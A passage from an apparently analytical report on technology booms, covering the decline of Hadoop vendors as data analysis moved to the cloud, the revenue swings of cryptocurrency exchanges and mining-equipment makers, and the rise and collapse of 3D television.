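Suppose a retailer runs one large job each night that keeps its 100 machines busy for two hours. It pays for 2,400 machine-hours a day and uses 200 of them. If it keeps its data in cloud storage instead, it can rent 100 machines for just those two hours. Even if a rented machine costs three times as much per hour, the processing bill falls by three quarters. At the same rates, a company whose machines are busy for 20 hours a day would pay two and a half times as much to rent.

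This arithmetic made the cloud a better choice for companies that ran large jobs only occasionally, and it was bad for vendors that charged by the server. Forrester quoted one insider as admitting that Hadoop's designers would have built it differently if they had understood the cloud.

Spark, a free program from the University of California, Berkeley, replaced MapReduce, the other half of Hadoop. MapReduce saves its results to disk after every job, so a machine-learning program that goes over the same data twenty times must read it from disk twenty times. Spark can keep the data in memory between passes, which is much faster. Cloudera adopted Spark early, so Spark did not hurt the vendors while it ran on Hadoop clusters. But Spark could also read data directly from cloud storage, and customers who used it that way did not need Hadoop at all. Spark's creators founded Databricks in 2013 to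 sell this combination of Spark and cloud storage.

Cloud data warehouses, such as Snowflake's, hid even more of the underlying system from users. An analyst can ask for last month's sales by region in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, without thinking about servers. Hadoop had SQL tools too, but the customer had to install them and keep them working with everything else. Datanami describes Hadoop packages with more than 30 components, and complaints from about 2015 about projects that never went into regular use.

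Some people in the industry thought that this complexity hurt Hadoop more than the cloud did. Buno Pati, who ran the data-software company Infoworks, compared Hadoop to an operating system that vendors had sold as if it came with applications. Customers then had to find scarce engineers to write the applications themselves. But the two explanations overlap, because the cloud services used much of the same technology and customers paid for them partly so that somebody else would deal with the complexity.

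The vendors' commitment to customers' own data centres was more reasonable than it now looks. According to Xu Chao's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Databricks' head of sales recalled that when the company first visited Wall Street banks, many of their technology chiefs said they would never move to the cloud. A decade later, banks were among Databricks' largest customers.

### What Hadoop did for its users

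The vendors' customers may have benefited even though the vendors lost money. The best evidence on this is *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value*, a 2014 paper by Prasanna Tambe of New York University.

Companies rarely report how much they spend on a particular technology, and Hadoop itself was free. Tambe therefore measured each company's investment in Hadoop by the number of workers with Hadoop skills it employed in each region, which he estimated from the employers, places and skills listed on LinkedIn profiles. He then compared these numbers with the companies' productivity from 2006 to 2011.

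Tambe found that Hadoop investment was associated with about 3% faster productivity growth, but only at companies that already had a lot of data and were in labour markets where other companies were also investing in Hadoop. Other companies saw no measurable benefit. More than 30% of workers with Hadoop skills were in Silicon Valley, which had only 4% of American IT jobs, so most of the country lacked the necessary labour market.

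Tambe (2016), in a summary with the same title, describes the "3% faster" result as an output elasticity of about 3%. A 1% increase in Hadoop investment goes with 0.03% more output, and doubling the investment goes with about 2% more. The phrase is easy to misread as an extra three percentage points of growth a year. For a company with $1 billion in output and a small Hadoop team, 2% more output would still be a very good return.

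Companies that hired Hadoop engineers in 2009 may also have been better managed, a common problem in such comparisons, and the study relies on LinkedIn profiles, where people do not always describe their skills accurately. But the dependence on local skills makes the result more believable. Tambe found no such pattern for older database technology, whose experts were available everywhere. The study of electronic medical records described earlier also found that local skills mattered.

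A more serious limitation for judging the boom is that Tambe's data end in 2011, the year Hortonworks was founded. They cover early adopters and almost none of the customers who produced the revenue in the table above. Later customers had more trained engineers to hire, which should have helped them, but many had less data and less need for Hadoop.

Faster analysis did not always make a company more successful either. Sears used Hadoop to cut the time it took to analyse its loyalty-card marketing from six weeks to one, and sometimes to a day, but it still filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

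### Failed technology or absorption?

One piece of evidence that Hadoop failed is that some customers paid for systems and then discarded them. Teradata's chief executive told Datanami in 2019 that big European customers were writing off $250 million of Hadoop investments. Teradata sold a competing product, but the trend he described was real. Forrester had predicted in 2017 that Hadoop would become, like the mainframe, an old technology that some companies still ran. Two years later, one of its analysts told CIO Dive that the firm's warning about the cloud had come true.

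The case for absorption is that those customers were still analysing large data sets, but with different software. Databricks' revenue run rate had passed $7 billion by August 2026 and was growing by more than 80% a year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*). Snowflake's revenue in its latest quarter was $1.74 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion*), or about $7 billion a year. Their combined annual rate of about $14 billion is more than 17 times Forrester's estimate for Hadoop in 2017.

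The verdict depends on what one follows from the 2010s to the present:

| Unit | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Product: Hadoop software | Cloud storage and Spark replaced it for most new work | Decline |
| Vendor: Cloudera, with Hortonworks | Sold in 2021 for about its 2018 value | Survival without much growth |
| Function: storing and analysing very large data sets | Databricks and Snowflake alone earn about $14 billion a year | Rapid growth |

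The optimists of 2014 were right that there was real demand for the function Hadoop served. Investors, however, could only buy shares in a vendor, so they had to judge the vendors rather than the function. Any base rate that includes Hadoop also depends on whether it counts the function or the vendors.

Defining Hadoop's function too broadly risks giving it too much credit. Companies had data warehouses long before Hadoop, and much of Snowflake's business would otherwise have gone to older database companies. Even if all $14 billion counts, it is less than a third of what Allied expected by 2020, although cloud providers' own data services would add to the total.

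Rapid growth in data analysis does not make it transformative either. If companies that produce a tenth of the economy's output had each gained 2% from better data analysis, total output would have had a one-time gain of 0.2%. American productivity grew slowly through most of the 2010s. A gain that small could have gone unnoticed amid the slow growth, but a large one could not.

The AI boom also explains part of the recent growth. Xu reports that Databricks now gets about $1.7 billion of its revenue from AI products. Snowflake's sales growth has risen from 29% to 45% in a year, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake Is Growing Product Revenue at 45%, Four Quarters Running* (2026) reports that Snowflake's chief executive credits demand from AI. Without AI, the industry that absorbed Hadoop would probably still be growing, but more slowly.

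## Cryptocurrency exchanges and mining in 2017 and 2021

Most customers of a cryptocurrency exchange pay to buy and sell an asset that they hope will rise in price, so the exchange's revenue rises and falls with that price. Sales at exchanges and makers of mining equipment boomed in 2017 and 2021 and dropped sharply after each peak. The industry has survived these drops. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had more revenue in 2025 than in any earlier year except 2021.

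A cryptocurrency is digital money with no central bank or company keeping the accounts. Many computers hold copies of a ledger, called a blockchain, which records who owns what. Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, dates from 2009.

### How exchanges and miners earn money

An exchange's revenue is its trading volume multiplied by its fee, and volume is the number of coins traded multiplied by the price per coin. If customers trade a million coins at $10,000 each and the fee is 0.5%, the exchange earns $50 million. If the price doubles and the number of coins traded stays the same, it earns $100 million. A rising price usually attracts more traders too, and if they double the number of coins traded, revenue reaches $200 million.

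Fees vary a lot between customers. According to Coinbase's *Form 8-K* (2026), consumers paid $734 million in fees to trade about $56 billion of coins in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 1.3%. Institutions such as hedge funds paid less than 0.1%. Fortune (2021) put Coinbase's average fee in early 2021 at almost 0.5%, an enormous margin by Wall Street standards.

Miners are the people and companies whose computers add transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner's computer has to find a number that meets a certain condition, which it can only do by guessing. The first miner to find one receives newly created bitcoin, plus fees from the users whose transactions are in the block. The new coins are usually worth far more than the fees.

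A miner wins a block about every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. Bitcoin's software halves the number of new coins per block about every four years. The 2026 price in the table comes from a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026), and the other two prices are round figures typical of each boom.

| Period | New coins per block | New coins per day | Price of one bitcoin | Miners' revenue per day, without fees |
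|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 12.5 | 1,800 | $15,000 | $27 million |
| 2021 | 6.25 | 900 | $50,000 | $45 million |
| 30 October 2026 | 3.125 | 450 | $76,800 | $35 million |

Miners earned two-thirds more per day in 2021 than in 2017, entirely because the price of the coins rose. They added the same number of blocks and received half as many coins.

Buying more machines doesn't produce more coins. If miners double their computing power, the software makes the guessing twice as hard, so blocks still arrive every ten minutes. A miner with 1% of the world's bitcoin mining power earns about $270,000 of the $27 million miners receive each day. If every miner doubles its number of machines, this miner still has 1% and earns $270,000, but pays twice as much for electricity. The extra machines do make the ledger harder to attack, which has some value to bitcoin holders.

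### Coinbase's revenue through three cycles

Coinbase published no accounts until it prepared to go public, so the figures for its first boom come from the press. BloombergQuint's *Coinbase to Bring in $1.3 Billion in Revenue Despite Crypto's Massive Slump* used an internal document for 2016, and The Block's *Coinbase brought in revenue of around $520 million in 2018* gives totals for 2017 and 2018. Coinbase's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020) covers 2019 and the first half of 2020, and edgar.tools collects annual totals from later filings.

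| Period | Revenue, $ million | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17 | – | BloombergQuint |
| 2017 | 923 | 54 times as much | The Block |
| 2018 | about 520 | −44% | The Block |
| 2019 | 534 | +3% | Coinbase |
| First half of 2020 | 377 | +36% | Coinbase |
| 2021 | 7,839 | – | edgar.tools |
| 2022 | 3,194 | −59% | edgar.tools |
| 2023 | 3,108 | −3% | edgar.tools |
| 2024 | 6,564 | +111% | edgar.tools |
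| 2025 | 7,181 | +9% | edgar.tools |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,216 | −35% | 蕃新聞 |

The 2018 figure is particularly rough. According to CoinDesk's *Coinbase Generated $520 Million in Revenue Last Year, Reuters Estimates*, Reuters estimated the total from the British subsidiary's revenue of $173 million and an executive's remark that Britain provided "almost a third" of it. But the three press figures add up to $1.46 billion, which is about the right size. Coinbase reported more than $2.5 billion in revenue from its founding to June 2020, which leaves about $1.6 billion for the years before 2019.

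Coinbase's managers, like outsiders, did not foresee the first fall. In 2018 they projected revenue of $1.3 billion for the year, but the company took in 60% less. The second boom was even more abrupt. Morningstar reports revenue of $1.8 billion in the first quarter of 2021, more than nine times as much as a year earlier. Schwartz (2023) reports in *Coinbase beats revenue estimates but still posts $2.6 billion loss for 2022* that net revenue in the last quarter of 2022 was 76% lower than a year earlier, and that Coinbase lost $2.6 billion that year.

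Coinbase's revenue is now falling for a third time. Quarterly revenue peaked at $2.27 billion at the end of 2024 and has since dropped by nearly half. Annual revenue was strong in 2025 but still lower than in 2021. Consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between those years, so the decline was more than a fifth in real terms.

Coinbase has become less dependent on trading. Transaction fees made up 96% of its revenue in 2020. Ansari, Tulsian and colleagues (2025), in *Coinbase's revenue mix increasingly driven by subscriptions*, correctly forecast that the share would fall to 59% in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was about half. But some of the newer income still depends on coin prices. Coinbase receives new coins for helping to run some blockchains, and this revenue fell 18% in the last quarter of 2025, mainly because the coins were worth less. Srinivasan (2026), in *Coinbase Q3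 revenue drops 35% as derivatives, prediction markets gain ground*, reports that derivatives and prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, brought in a quarter of transaction revenue; customers of these new products are still mostly speculating.

Trading volume can make an exchange's growth look stronger than revenue does. Coinbase's volume rose 156% in 2025, while its transaction revenue rose only 2%. Derivatives explain much of the gap. A trader can put up $1,000 for a contract that gains or loses as much as $10,000 of bitcoin would, and Coinbase counts the full $10,000 as volume.

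Coinbase's customers paid real money, and unlike the Hadoop vendors, the company has often been profitable. It earned $322 million in 2020. But its profits can also be misleading. It reported a profit of $719 million for the third quarter of 2026, but about $715 million of that came from a rise in the value of coins it owned, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026). Its adjusted profit for the quarter was $78 million.

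### Bitmain, Nvidia and the demand for mining machines

Miners spend much of their income on equipment. In the first boom, most of that money went to Bitmain, a Beijing company whose chips only do the calculations needed for mining. Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* puts its 2017 market share at 74.5% by sales revenue. Bitmain published its accounts in September 2018, when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. The sales figures below come from CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO*.

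| Period | Revenue from machines | Machines sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $108 million | 230,000 | $470 |
| 2017 | $2,260 million | 1,620,000 | $1,400 |
| First half of 2018 | about $2,600 million | 2,560,000 | $1,020 |

Bitmain's total revenue in 2016 was only $278 million, according to City AM's *Crypto giant Bitmain reveals all in prospectus for Hong Kong IPO*. Almost all the growth in 2017 came in the second half of the year, when hardware sales were more than nine times as high as in the first half, by the calculation in Ledger Insights' *Bitmain unveils IPO, reveals 90% revenue from hardware*. Sales grew by another 31% in the first half of 2018, but Bitmain had to sell its machines for about 27% less on average, and its gross profit on them stopped growing.

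Demand for mining machines swings more than the price of bitcoin does. For example, a $1,400 machine that earns $14 a day in coins and uses $4 of electricity makes a profit of $10 a day, so it pays for itself in 140 days. If the price of bitcoin halves, the machine earns $7 a day, its profit falls to $3, and it takes 467 days to pay for itself. By then newer machines will probably have taken much of its share of the coins, so miners who would have bought it before the price fell have little reason to buy it now.

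TechNode (2018) reports that Bitmain earned 94.3% of its income in the first half of 2018 by selling machines to cryptocurrency miners. But customers paid for 27% of their 2017 purchases in cryptocurrency, and coins made up 30% of the company's assets at the end of that year. Selling equipment therefore did not protect Bitmain from falling prices, which reduced both its sales and the value of its coins. Bitcoin fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to below $4,000 at the end of 2018, and Bitmain's application to list its shares lapsed the following March.

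Some miners bought ordinary graphics chips instead, which work well for mining certain other cryptocurrencies. Nvidia had designed these chips for video games and reported the sales as gaming revenue. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that mining had driven a significant part of that revenue's growth in Nvidia's 2018 fiscal year. It also found that Nvidia knew this and failed to disclose it in two quarterly reports (SEC, 2022). The company paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

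An investor who read those reports would have seen fast growth in a well-established business. Gamers buy new chips fairly steadily, whereas miners stop buying when coin prices fall. In September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining with a method that uses very little computing power. This removed miners' main reason to buy graphics chips.

### How many people pay with cryptocurrency

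Bitcoin's inventor proposed it as a way for people to pay each other without a bank. The best evidence on whether Americans use cryptocurrency for payments comes from an annual household survey, which the Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026) reports:

| Share of US adults who, in the past year, | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought or held cryptocurrency as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
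| used it to buy something or make a payment | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| used it to send money to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Over these years Coinbase's revenue fell by 60% and then more than doubled, while the share of adults who paid for something with cryptocurrency stayed at 1% or 2%. In a separate 2024 survey that the Federal Reserve cites, 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the previous month, compared with 72% who had used a credit card and 83% who had used cash.

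Even among people without bank accounts, who might seem to have the most to gain, only 6% used cryptocurrency for payments or transfers in 2025, compared with 2% of people with accounts. Users surveyed most often gave the recipient's preference as their main reason (26%), followed by speed (19%), privacy (17%) and lower cost (14%).

Some recipients of cryptocurrency are criminals. Among adults who had experienced fraud other than credit-card fraud, 9% said it involved cryptocurrency, a high share for a payment method that so few people use. About 65% of those victims lost money they never got back, roughly twice the share for fraud involving debit cards.

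The survey leaves out payments between businesses and covers only the United States, where the currency is stable and most people already have cheap ways to pay. A shopkeeper in a country with 50% inflation has a much better reason to hold digital dollars. On the other hand, the Federal Reserve conducts the survey online, which may overstate the use of new technology.

### When small investors bought and how many lost money

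The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and use, has studied what drew people to exchanges. Its paper *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 200 exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. The apps' average daily users rose from about 119,000 to more than 32 million at the peak.

The number of users closely followed the price of bitcoin, about two months behind on average. This suggests that rising prices attracted people, but new buyers can also push prices up. Auer and colleagues therefore looked at two events that changed the price for reasons unrelated to new buyers: a Chinese crackdown on mining in 2021 and unrest in Kazakhstan, another mining centre, in early 2022. The price changes during both events strongly affected how many people in other countries joined. The price also predicted new users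 better than measures of economic uncertainty did, which counts against the idea that most people bought bitcoin as a refuge in bad times.

The researchers could not see what users bought, so they estimated losses in two ways. About 73% of users had downloaded their app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022. Anyone in this group who bought bitcoin on the day of the download had lost money by then. For the second estimate, the researchers assumed that each user bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month afterwards. On that assumption, 81% had lost money, and the typical user had put in $900 and lost $431.

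Large holders did better. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) examined two crashes in 2022. In the days after each crash, accounts with more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings, while accounts with less than one bitcoin added to theirs.

Estimates of losses depend heavily on their date. Bitcoin cost about $76,800 at the end of October 2026, more than its 2021 peak of $69,000, so anybody who bought it during the years the BIS studied and never sold had a gain, at least before inflation. Nobody knows how many people kept their bitcoin through a fall of about 75%. Many other coins never recovered. People who bought bitcoin above $120,000 in October 2025 and still held it a year later had a loss. The BIS researchers' finding that people bought after prices had risen has held up better than their estimate of how many lost money.

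Gains and losses on coins show little about the technology's effect on the economy. When someone sells a bitcoin for five times what they paid, the seller has more to spend and the buyer has less, but the economy produces nothing extra. Only the exchange's fee counts as revenue, and the exchange collects it whether or not anyone ever uses the coin to pay for something.

The crash of 2022 was a rough test of how much the rest of the economy depended on cryptocurrency, which lost more than $1.8 trillion in value over the year. Cornelli and colleagues compared countries in the week after each of the two shocks and found that share prices and lending conditions were hardly any worse where more people used exchange apps. A week is too short to detect slow effects, and an industry can be useful even if its collapse wouldn't cause a financial crisis. But if businesses had relied on cryptocurrency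 to pay suppliers or raise money, the damage should have been easier to find.

### Stablecoins and the case that the technology is still spreading

Supporters can reply that speculation came first and that practical uses are only now arriving. In 2020 Coinbase told investors that cryptocurrency could become "as revolutionary and widely adopted as the internet" and that this would take decades. The internet also had a speculative boom, and its wider effects on the economy came later.

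Stablecoins are the best evidence for this view. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, so it avoids the price swings that make bitcoin a poor way to pay. The issuer of USDC, the second-largest stablecoin, takes a dollar for each token and keeps the money in safe assets such as short-term government debt. The average value of USDC in circulation grew from about $25 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $76 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

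The law has also changed since TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on trading rules instead of safe reserves, fell from one dollar to almost nothing within days in May 2022. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires American issuers to back their tokens fully with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets. That gives banks and shops less reason to fear that a stablecoin will fail. The Federal Reserve's 2025 figures could not have shown much of the law's effect because the law was only a few months old.

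Cross-border payments are probably the most promising use. An international bank transfer may pass through several banks, some of which close at night and at weekends, while a stablecoin can arrive within minutes at any time. Suppose a worker in Texas sends $200 to a relative in the Philippines, and a transfer company would charge 6%, or $12. With a stablecoin, the worker has to buy the tokens and the relative has to exchange them for pesos. The total is about $4 if each step costs 1%, but the saving disappears if each costs 3%. The saving would be largest if shops in the Philippines accepted the stablecoin, since the relative would not need to exchange it.

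In 2025 few Americans were sending cryptocurrency abroad. Only 1% of adults had sent it to friends or family, and a third of those, or about one adult in 300, had sent some of it abroad. Businesses may be adopting stablecoins faster than households, but the growth of USDC is not enough to show that they are, because traders also use stablecoins to hold money between purchases of other coins.

Stablecoin revenue is no better as a measure of payments, because it comes from interest on the reserves. Coinbase, which helped found USDC, receives a share of that interest. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned $172 million on the $17.8 billion of USDC held in its own products, an annual rate of about 3.9%, and $192 million on the $58.4 billion held elsewhere, or about 1.3%.

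This income depends on both interest rates and the number of tokens. Coinbase's stablecoin revenue rose from $246 million in 2022 to $694 million in 2023, even though the average amount of USDC in circulation fell by about 39% between the first and last quarters of 2023, because higher American interest rates made each token more profitable. 蕃新聞 reports that the USDC held on Coinbase later reached a record average of $22 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but stablecoin revenue was $307 million, 16% lower than three quarters earlier. The $22 billion was about 30% of all USDC, so the total was roughly $73 billion and had not grown since the end of 2025.

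The evidence so far fits a lasting but limited industry whose revenue swings widely. This judgement is less certain than the one about American reactors, because Bitcoin is only 17 years old and clear rules for stablecoins are very recent.

### What would count as economy-wide change

Cheaper payments alone would probably have a small effect. Suppose that making and processing payments takes 1% of a country's output, and that stablecoins halve this cost over ten years. The country would gain 0.5% of output once, or about 0.05 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade. Economists would struggle to detect this in the productivity figures. In Baily and colleagues' classification of inventions, it would be a small version of the light bulb.

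The technology would have a larger effect only if it changed how other industries work. Some blockchains can run "smart contracts", programs that make payments automatically when certain conditions are met. An insurer could use one to pay farmers as soon as weather stations recorded a drought, without sending anyone to inspect the crops. If that made insurance cheap enough for millions of farmers who now have none, they might plant riskier but more productive crops, which would raise agricultural output.

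Changes like these should appear in statistics other than coin prices and trading volume, such as a lower average cost of sending money abroad, a growing share of wages and invoices paid in stablecoins, and faster productivity growth in the industries that adopted them first. In the United States, an early sign would be the share of adults who pay with cryptocurrency in a given month rising from 0.3% to, say, 10%. Coinbase's revenue might hardly change if that happened, because a stablecoin earns the same interest whether its owner spends it every day or leaves it untouched for a year.

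## 3D television, 2010 to 2017

Television makers shipped about 2 million 3D sets in 2010 and 45 million in 2013, but by 2017 the last large makers had dropped the feature. As with stablecoins, the sellers' income hardly depended on whether anyone used the product. Many people owned a 3D set only because the larger and better televisions came with 3D.

### How the sets worked

People see depth partly because their eyes are a few centimetres apart and receive slightly different views. A 3D television imitates this by showing two slightly different pictures, and the viewer wears glasses that let each eye see only one of them.

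Samsung's sets used active-shutter glasses. The screen alternates between left-eye and right-eye pictures, and a signal from the television synchronizes the glasses so that each lens goes dark while the other eye's picture is on the screen. Each lens contains a liquid crystal layer that turns opaque when it receives a voltage. At 120 pictures a second, each eye gets 60, which is fast enough to look continuous. The glasses needed batteries, and one brand's glasses often didn't work with another brand's television.

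LG came to favour polarised glasses, like those in many cinemas. A thin film covering the screen polarises alternate rows of the picture differently, and each lens lets through light from only one set. The glasses are lightweight and cheap because they contain no electronics, but each eye sees only half the rows, or 540 of the 1,080 on a high-definition set.

### Why makers promoted 3D

Makers had sold many televisions by persuading people to replace bulky sets with flat ones, but those sales were running out. Thayer reports in *Fewer U.S. Consumers Interested in Buying New TVs* that by 2013 most American consumers owned at least one flat-panel set. Worldwide shipments of all televisions grew 11% in 2010 and 1% in 2011, then fell 7% in 2012 and 6% in 2013, according to Satellite Markets' *Global TV Market Contracts for Second Straight Year in 2013* (2014).

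James Cameron's film *Avatar*, which opened in late 2009, seemed to offer the television industry an opportunity. Many people paid to see it in 3D, and it became the highest-grossing film in history. Television brands expected 3D to be as big a change as the move from black and white to colour, according to Electronics360's *What We Learned from 3-D TV's Early Market Failure* (2013). Screen makers hoped that 3D would revive demand and let them charge more, an analyst explained in Digital TV News' *3D LCD TV Panel Shipments Grow 104% in Q1'11, DisplaySearch Reports*.

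### Shipments and forecasts

The table gives millions of sets worldwide. Most of the counts and forecasts came from two market research firms, DisplaySearch and iSuppli, which later became part of IHS. DisplaySearch's counts appear in Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013) and Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014). The forecasts come from Audioholics' *Global 3D TV Shipments to Hit 4.2 million in 2010* (2010), Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011) and Advanced Television's *3D TV shipments up 500% in 2011* (2011).

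| Year | Shipments counted by DisplaySearch | iSuppli forecast, mid-2010 | DisplaySearch forecast, January 2011 | IHS iSuppli forecast, May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.26 | 4.2 | 3.2 | – |
| 2011 | 24.14 | 12.9 | nearly 18 | 23.4 |
| 2012 | 41.45 | 27.4 | – | 54.2 |
| 2013 | 44.97 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | – | – | over 91 | over 100 |
| 2015 | – | 78.1 | – | 159.2 |

The early forecasts for 2011 to 2013 were too low. Shipments were nearly double iSuppli's first forecast for 2011 and about 50% above its first forecast for 2012. In April 2010 DisplaySearch forecast 27 million sets for 2013 (Digital TV News' *DisplaySearch Upgrades 3D-Capable TV Shipment Forecast* (2010)), and makers shipped two-thirds more. Anyone who compared the forecasts with actual shipments in early 2012 would have had good reason for optimism.

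The forecasters themselves had become far more optimistic. McAdams reported in *3DTVs Being Purchased Without Glasses* that between July and October 2010, DisplaySearch raised its forecast for 2014 from 42.9 million 3D televisions to 90 million, while cutting its estimate for 2010. By May 2011, iSuppli had doubled its forecast for 2015 to 159 million, equal to about 70% of all televisions shipped in 2013. ABI Research was more cautious, predicting nearly 50 million for 2015 (Satellite Markets, *3D TV Shipments Will Approach 50 million in 2015*, 2010).

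American sales fell first. Dealers bought 4.5 million 3D sets in 2012 and an estimated 3.7 million in 2013, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Worldwide shipments still rose slightly in 2013, helped by Chinese makers such as Skyworth, which put 3D in 45% of its sets. *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead* cites figures from the research firm NPD showing that 3D sets fell from 23% of spending on televisions in 2012 to 16% in 2015 and 8% in 2016.

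### Who withdrew, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | AT&T drops the sports channel ESPN 3D from its television service |
| June 2012 | DirecTV turns its 24-hour 3D channel into a part-time one |
| 2013 | Vizio stops offering 3D sets |
| June 2013 | ESPN announces that it will close ESPN 3D by the end of the year |
| July 2013 | The BBC announces that it will suspend 3D after a *Doctor Who* special in November |
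| August 2013 | Foxtel closes its 3D channel in Australia |
| June 2015 | Sky closes its British 3D channel and moves the programmes to its on-demand service |
| 2016 | Samsung drops 3D |
| 2017 | LG and Sony drop 3D |

TV Technology's *Au Revoir, ESPN 3D* quotes a statement in which ESPN blamed "limited viewer adoption" for the channel's closure. Most broadcasters gave up on 3D by 2013, the best year for shipments of 3D sets. The largest set makers, which needed people to buy the sets but not necessarily to watch 3D broadcasts, carried on for another three or four years.

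### What the shipments counted

Adding 3D to a television soon became cheap. The trade magazine TWICE reported in 2011 that the extra price of a screen that worked with shutter glasses had fallen from over $50 to $25 in a year.

Suppose a maker sells a million large televisions a year, and 100,000 of the buyers want 3D. If the feature adds only $25 to the cost of each set, the maker may find it simpler to put 3D in every large set than to produce a separate model, especially if it expects its rivals to do the same. It then ships a million 3D sets a year, though still only 100,000 buyers want 3D.

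After disappointing sales in 2010, television makers stopped presenting 3D as a reason to buy a new set and in 2011 began to include it as one feature among several. In *3D-Enabled TV Sets on the Rise Worldwide*, Abraham (2011) told producers of 3D programmes not to worry about finding an audience, because set makers would "make it difficult not to buy a 3D-enabled set". Some makers already offered 3D on more than half their models.

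The price premium gives a rough upper limit on how much buyers paid for 3D. In March 2010 iSuppli expected the first 3D sets to cost $600 to $700 more than similar 2D ones (Digital TV News, *Global 3-D TV Shipments Set to Soar to 78 Million Units*, 2010). By September 2012 the difference was about $200 on a 42-inch set costing $900 (Nakashima, *Who's watching?*, 2012). If that held for all 41 million sets shipped in 2012, buyers spent about $37 billion on 3D televisions, of which $8 billion was the premium. Even the $8 billion overstates demand for 3D, since the more expensive sets usually had other improvements that mattered more to buyers, such as better lighting and smoother motion.

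Low sales of 3D glasses were an early sign of weak interest in 3D television. In October 2010 DisplaySearch found that most countries in Western Europe had bought fewer pairs of glasses than 3D sets, while a healthy level would have been about two pairs per set. Its analyst Paul Gray said that buyers were at best preparing for the future, and at worst could not find a premium set without 3D. However, some makers included glasses with their televisions, so the comparison may understate how many households had a pair.

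American sales of 3D sets rose 74% in the year to early 2012, but only 14% of people planning to buy a flat-panel television called 3D a "must have", according to CDRinfo's *3D TV Sales Grow But Consumer Engagement with 3D Remains Low* (2012). Another 68% thought it would be nice to have and that they might use it one day.

There is less evidence on how much owners watched. Nakashima reports that fewer than 115,000 American homes were tuned to a 3D channel at any one time in 2012, when the country had about 6.9 million 3D sets. That is at most one set in 60, or an average of at most 24 minutes a day per set. The true figure may have been much lower, because the audience was too small for the ratings company Nielsen to measure properly. These figures leave out films on disc. ESPN 3D nominally reached 60 million homes because ESPN included it in its negotiations with cable and satellite companies,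 so that number is as misleading a measure of viewing as the number of 3D sets.

In an IHS survey of 1,000 Americans in August 2013, 9% owned a 3D set, and 22% of those owners had never used the 3D function. That 22% is only about 20 people, so the true share could easily be from 13% to 31%. StreamTV Insider reported more favourable results in 2011 from a survey of 3,065 owners. About 60% used their sets to watch 3D, and 85% said they would prefer to watch at least half their programmes in 3D. But an industry group commissioned the survey, and people who bought 3D sets that early had paid a high premium and were more likely to want the feature.

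British viewers were willing to wear 3D glasses for a special occasion. The Register's *BBC abandons 3D TV, cites 'disappointing' results* (2013) reports that about half of the estimated 1.5 million owners watched the BBC's 3D coverage of the London Olympics. Only 5% of viewers watched the Queen's Christmas message in 3D.

There is strong evidence that few people bought a television for its 3D, and weaker but fairly consistent evidence that owners rarely used it. LG gave low use as one of its reasons for dropping the feature.

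### Why 3D failed

**Glasses.** In NPD's 2012 survey, 80% of consumers considered the glasses a drawback, but a complaint doesn't show that the glasses caused 3D television to fail. In a 2011 survey reported by MarketingProfs, only 30% of buyers who didn't plan to get a 3D set mentioned them. LG's share of 3D sales rose from 6% in 2010 to 18% in 2012 as it moved to cheaper polarised glasses, which suggests that better glasses helped sell sets, but LG dropped 3D too. People were also willing to wear 3D glasses in cinemas. They may have minded them more at home because they talk, look at their phones and walk in and out of the room there, all of which are more annoying with the glasses on.

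When people look at something close, their eyes turn inwards and refocus together. If a ball on a 3D television seems to hover one metre from a viewer sitting three metres from the screen, the viewer's eyes turn as if to look at the ball but must keep focusing on the screen. Large mismatches like this cause eyestrain, although producers of commercial 3D try to keep them small.

*Are There Side Effects to Watching 3D Movies?* (Solimini, 2013) surveyed 497 adults about sickness before and after they saw films in a cinema. Some sickness was reported by 54.8% after the 3D film and 14.1% after the 2D one. This is good evidence that 3D makes some people feel worse, but the symptoms were self-reported, and the volunteers knew which kind of film they were watching.

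3D television looks unlikely to cause lasting harm. *Viewing 3D TV over two months produces no discernible effects* (Read, Godfrey and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which 30 households received new televisions, 20 of them 3D and 10 ordinary. The researchers tested 116 people from 28 of these households before and after two months of viewing, and found no change in eyesight, balance or coordination that they could attribute to 3D. The study was too small to detect slight effects. It tested for lasting changes, so it doesn't contradict Solimini's finding about how people feel straight after a film.

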